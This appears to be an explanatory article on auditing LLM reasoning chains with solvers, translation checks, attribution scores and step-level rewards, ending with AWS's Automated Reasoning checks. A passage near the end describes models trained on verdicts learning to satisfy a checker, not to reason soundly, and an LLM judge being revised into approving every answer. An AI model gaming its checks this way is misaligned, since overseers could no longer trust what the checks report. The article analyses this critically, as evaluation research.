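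The solver runs before the judge so that the judge has less to read. If the solver shows that a conclusion depends on two premises, the judge can assess those two instead of the whole argument. A solver's pass is also stronger evidence than a judge's. *Position* (2026), which argues that symbolic checkers should decide what a system accepts, points out that a neural judge can offer only probabilistic soundness, while a solver remains a sound gatekeeper even when a language model translates for it. That soundness covers only the formula, so silent corrections made in translation still get through, and a person should read some of the passes as well as the failures.

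### One chain through the whole audit

Suppose a company pays a bonus to the region with the highest total sales over two quarters, provided its figures include no one-off order. A model reads the sales table used earlier, in which East's sales rose from 90 to 200 units, and writes:

1. North sold 120 + 150 = 260 units.
2. South sold 250 units and East sold 290.
3. East therefore sold the most.
4. East's increase came from growing demand, and its figures include no one-off order.
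5. East therefore gets the bonus.

Software recalculates the sum in step 1 and gets 270, so the step fails. A program then reads the table and confirms that 120 and 150 are North's figures, which means the model added wrongly but did not misread the data. The program also confirms both totals in step 2.

For step 3, the auditor gives the solver the program's totals instead of the chain's, and these entail that East sold the most. Step 5 does not follow from step 3 and the bonus rule alone, because East might have had a one-off order. It follows if the auditor adds step 4 as a premise, so the answer depends on step 4.

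The judge receives step 4 and the table, and should report that quarterly totals can't support a claim about individual orders. A person then has to look up East's orders.

The audit found two faults that call for different actions. Step 1 is false, but the conclusion also follows from the correct total, so the auditor only needs to correct the figure. Step 4 may well be true, but the company shouldn't pay the bonus until someone has checked it. Reporting only that three of the five steps passed would hide this difference. *Prove What You Can* found that the overall status it gives a chain (fully, partially or not validated) predicts reliability, but someone acting on an audit also needs to know which steps failed and what depends on them.

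### Separating reasoning faults from translation faults

When a solver rejects a step, either the reasoning or the translation may be wrong. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell which by having a language model translate each chain into Prolog, a logic programming language, once directly and once after restating the steps more strictly to expose hidden assumptions.

A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs. It treats the translation as faulty if they differ greatly, or if a failure disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable. The system then tests whether each step the Self-Auditor approves is consistent with the earlier steps and follows from them. It reports the failing step with evidence, such as a counterexample, and a model either edits that step or rewrites the chain from there.

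Comparing the two programs can't reveal a silent correction that both contain, which is a particular risk because the same model writes both. A step needs to pass in only one approved translation, so a single silent correction that the Self-Auditor misses could let a false step pass.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 chains that people had checked, drawn from eight datasets. They call a chain "faithful" if its answer is right and it has no verifiable defect, so the test does not measure causal faithfulness. SymDiag had an overall F1 score of 70.7, higher than the scores of an LLM judge, a reward model and a method based on a theorem prover. The score alone doesn't show how many flaws SymDiag missed. If half the chains were flawed, a checker that flagged every chain would score 66.7 for detecting flawed ones.

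Repeated feedback from the Self-Auditor raised the share of cases that passed through the system from 53.4% to 81.4%. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero, and programs that failed to run fell from 5.5% to under 1%. These translation errors were mainly faults in Prolog syntax, so fixing them improves coverage but doesn't show that the programs mean the same as the text.

SymDiag also found that small models often made arithmetic errors or left out premises, while the larger gpt-oss-20b more often invented rules or confused types of things. Recalculating sums will therefore probably find fewer faults in the chains of stronger models, leaving more for the later checks to catch.

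### Adding an estimate of what the model relied on

A solver can pass a step because of facts that the model never used. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for questions that come with a supporting text. The method translates the facts in the text and each step of the chain into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on for each step using counterfactual attribution, which generally means estimating how the output would have differed if a fact had been changed or removed.

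An SMT solver and an LLM judge of entailment then check each step, which receives three scores:

- **Groundedness:** whether the full text supports the step.
- **Validity:** whether the facts the model relied on support it.
- **Utility:** whether the step helps to reach the final answer.

The earlier chain B shows why the first two scores differ. In it, the model inferred from East's best single quarter that East sold the most. The full table supports that conclusion, so the step is grounded, but it is not valid if the model relied only on that quarter.

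Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA. It also identified steps that harmed the model's final decision.

The method addresses both questions of an audit, but its validity score is reliable only if the attribution is accurate. If the text states East's total twice, removing either statement may have no effect, and the model may seem to have relied on neither. NSF-CoT combines the three scores into one, but an auditor should keep them separate, because an unsupported step and a well-supported but useless one need different responses.

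### Checking while the model is still writing

The methods so far check a finished chain. LogicTrack, by Hu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind VERA), checks each step before the model writes the next, so that later steps don't build on a faulty one. Each step gets a reward:

reward = λ × *F* + (1 − λ) × *V*

*F* is 1 if the step's premises come from the question or acceptable common knowledge and don't contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. *V* is 1 if the solver proves the step, and 0 if it refutes the step or the translation stays malformed after several attempts. If the solver can't decide, *V* is α, a constant between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets the balance between *F* and *V*.

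The table shows how this works if λ and α are both 0.5, values chosen here for illustration.

| Step | *F* | *V* | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good premises, proved | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Good premises, undecided | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Rewrite |
| Good premises, refuted | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Rewrite |
| Unsupported premise, proved | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Rewrite |

The system accepts a step if its reward is at least 0.8 and the average reward so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise it tells the model what failed and asks for a new version. After two failed retries, it accepts the highest-scoring version anyway. The threshold for the average matters only after a failed step has been accepted this way, because steps that all score at least 0.8 can't average less than 0.5. A finished chain can therefore contain failed steps, and a user needs to know which ones.

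Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of questions it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's average accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 81.1%.

On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Gemini's share of unverified steps fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but its accuracy also fell, from 79.3% to 77.6% (92 to 90 right answers out of 116). The reasoning may still have improved, because replacing a flawed chain with a sound one doesn't change an answer that was already right.

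But the share could have fallen without any improvement in the reasoning. The same translator (GPT-4o-mini) and solver that guided the model also scored the result. If each attempt at a step had an independent 24.4% chance of passing, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.756³, or about 43%. Retrying alone could then explain more than half of the fall. The effect would be smaller if the same steps kept failing for the same reason.

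Splitting easy steps also lowers the share of unverified steps. If one step out of four is unverified, the share is 25%. If the model splits each of the other three steps in two, the share falls to 14%, although the argument is the same.

Accuracy can also improve without verifiability. On tax-law questions, Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a reward based only on *F*. Its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.0%, but its share of unverified steps also rose, from 39.1% to 48.8%. With the full reward, accuracy was almost the same (63.6%), but the unverified share was 9.9%.

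LogicTrack also did not always make Gemini's steps easier to verify. The share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks, including from 55.0% to 68.4% on the tax-law questions. To find out whether the FOLIO chains really improved, people would have to label steps from before and after LogicTrack was applied without knowing which were which. Checking the steps with a different translator and solver would give weaker but still useful evidence.

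Early checks matter most when a model acts on its reasoning. An AI agent may store a false step in its memory and use it again, even if its first answer was right. In *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks for faults such as missing assumptions and circular arguments before it acts. It edits only the faulty part and checks again until it finds none. However, a language model does the checking, so a clean result means only that this model found no more faults.

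### Training on the verdicts

Developers can also use an audit's verdicts to train models. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chains that VeriCoT had verified. They also used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses, and relied on VeriCoT's verdicts to decide which chain was better. They report an 18% relative improvement in the model's ability to write logically consistent chains, and that its accuracy in biomedical and legal reasoning did not fall. An 18% relative improvement would raise a rate of 20% to 23.6%.

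Hu and colleagues built about 6,000 training examples from LogicTrack's records. Many contain a rejected step, a backtracking marker, and a verified continuation. Models trained on these examples can backtrack without a solver. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.6% to 63.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 66.3% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

There is less evidence that the steps improved. With the eight benchmarks weighted equally, the average share of unverified steps rose from 41.5% to 43.2% for Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% for Mistral. It fell from 50.8% to 46.5% for Qwen, but only because the untrained model wrote no steps on one benchmark.

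Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some of the ability to write verifiable steps carried over. They base this on a measure that weights each right answer by the share of its steps that passed, so it rises when a model gets more answers right, even if its reasoning is no better. For Llama, the average share of verified steps behind right answers was about 58% both before and after training. The gain in accuracy may come from the choice of examples, since the researchers kept only chains with right answers.

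A model trained on verdicts may also learn what the checker accepts instead of how to reason well. It could restate premises as new steps, leave out caveats that are hard to translate, or word a claim so that the translator tends to correct it. An experiment that involved no training illustrates the problem. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues had a model revise its answers about policy documents up to ten times, using feedback from a checker. One LLM judge approved 38.7% of the original answers, 93.1% after one revision and all of them by the end.

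These included answers to 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents. Some of the revised answers may have been that the question couldn't be answered, in which case the judge was right to approve them. When Amazon's logic-based checker replaced the judge, only one of the 14 passed.

To detect this kind of learning, developers should keep at least one checker and a set of human-labelled chains out of training. They should also repeat any planted-error tests after training, because a checker that worked well on the old model's mistakes may miss the new model's.

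### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services made a service called Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. It checks a chatbot's answers against a set of rules, such as an airline's refund policy, but doesn't audit a reasoning chain step by step.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service that turns a customer's uploaded document into logical rules and variables. The customer reviews the rules, tests them on sample questions and deploys them. When a chatbot gives an answer, language models translate it into the same variables and the service tests it against the rules. The service reports its findings but doesn't block the answer, so the customer's software has to decide whether to show it, revise it or ask the user for more information.

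An and colleagues, most of them at AWS, explain that three language models translate each answer separately. A solver compares the translations, and by default all three must agree. An answer is "valid" if the rules and the stated facts entail it, "invalid" if they contradict it, and "satisfiable" if they do neither. Other results cover facts that conflict with the rules, ambiguous or missing translations, and problems that are too complex.

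In one example, a park charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the low-season total is $35.75, so the chatbot is right. But visitors can also buy $15 of credit for $9, which limits the discount to 25% and lowers the total to about $35.34, which the senior can afford. The service returned "satisfiable" and showed both cases, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

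AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) does not define the figure in its title. The closest published result is the 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues report. They tested 563 answers three times each, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

| | Answer was valid | Answer was not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Service approved it | 169 | 10 |
| Service did not approve it | 962 | 548 |

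The reported soundness is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, or 1 − 10/1,689. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the service's 179 approvals, 94.4% were correct. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and 42.4% of all its decisions were correct.

An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that companies want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. Companies can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee. A panel of LLM judges that had to be unanimous made 30 wrong approvals instead of 10, but also approved 366 valid answers instead of 169. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than an unnecessary review.

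Correcting the rules by hand can improve both rates. In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, it raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The work took several hours, and only about a third of the test cases were new to the people who did it. One problem was that the policy denies refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions. The automatic translation missed this connection, so its rules contradicted each other for a passenger the airline had refused to let board.

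Even a correct "valid" result covers only what the variables represent. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a doctor's note, but the note is fake. If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may return "valid".
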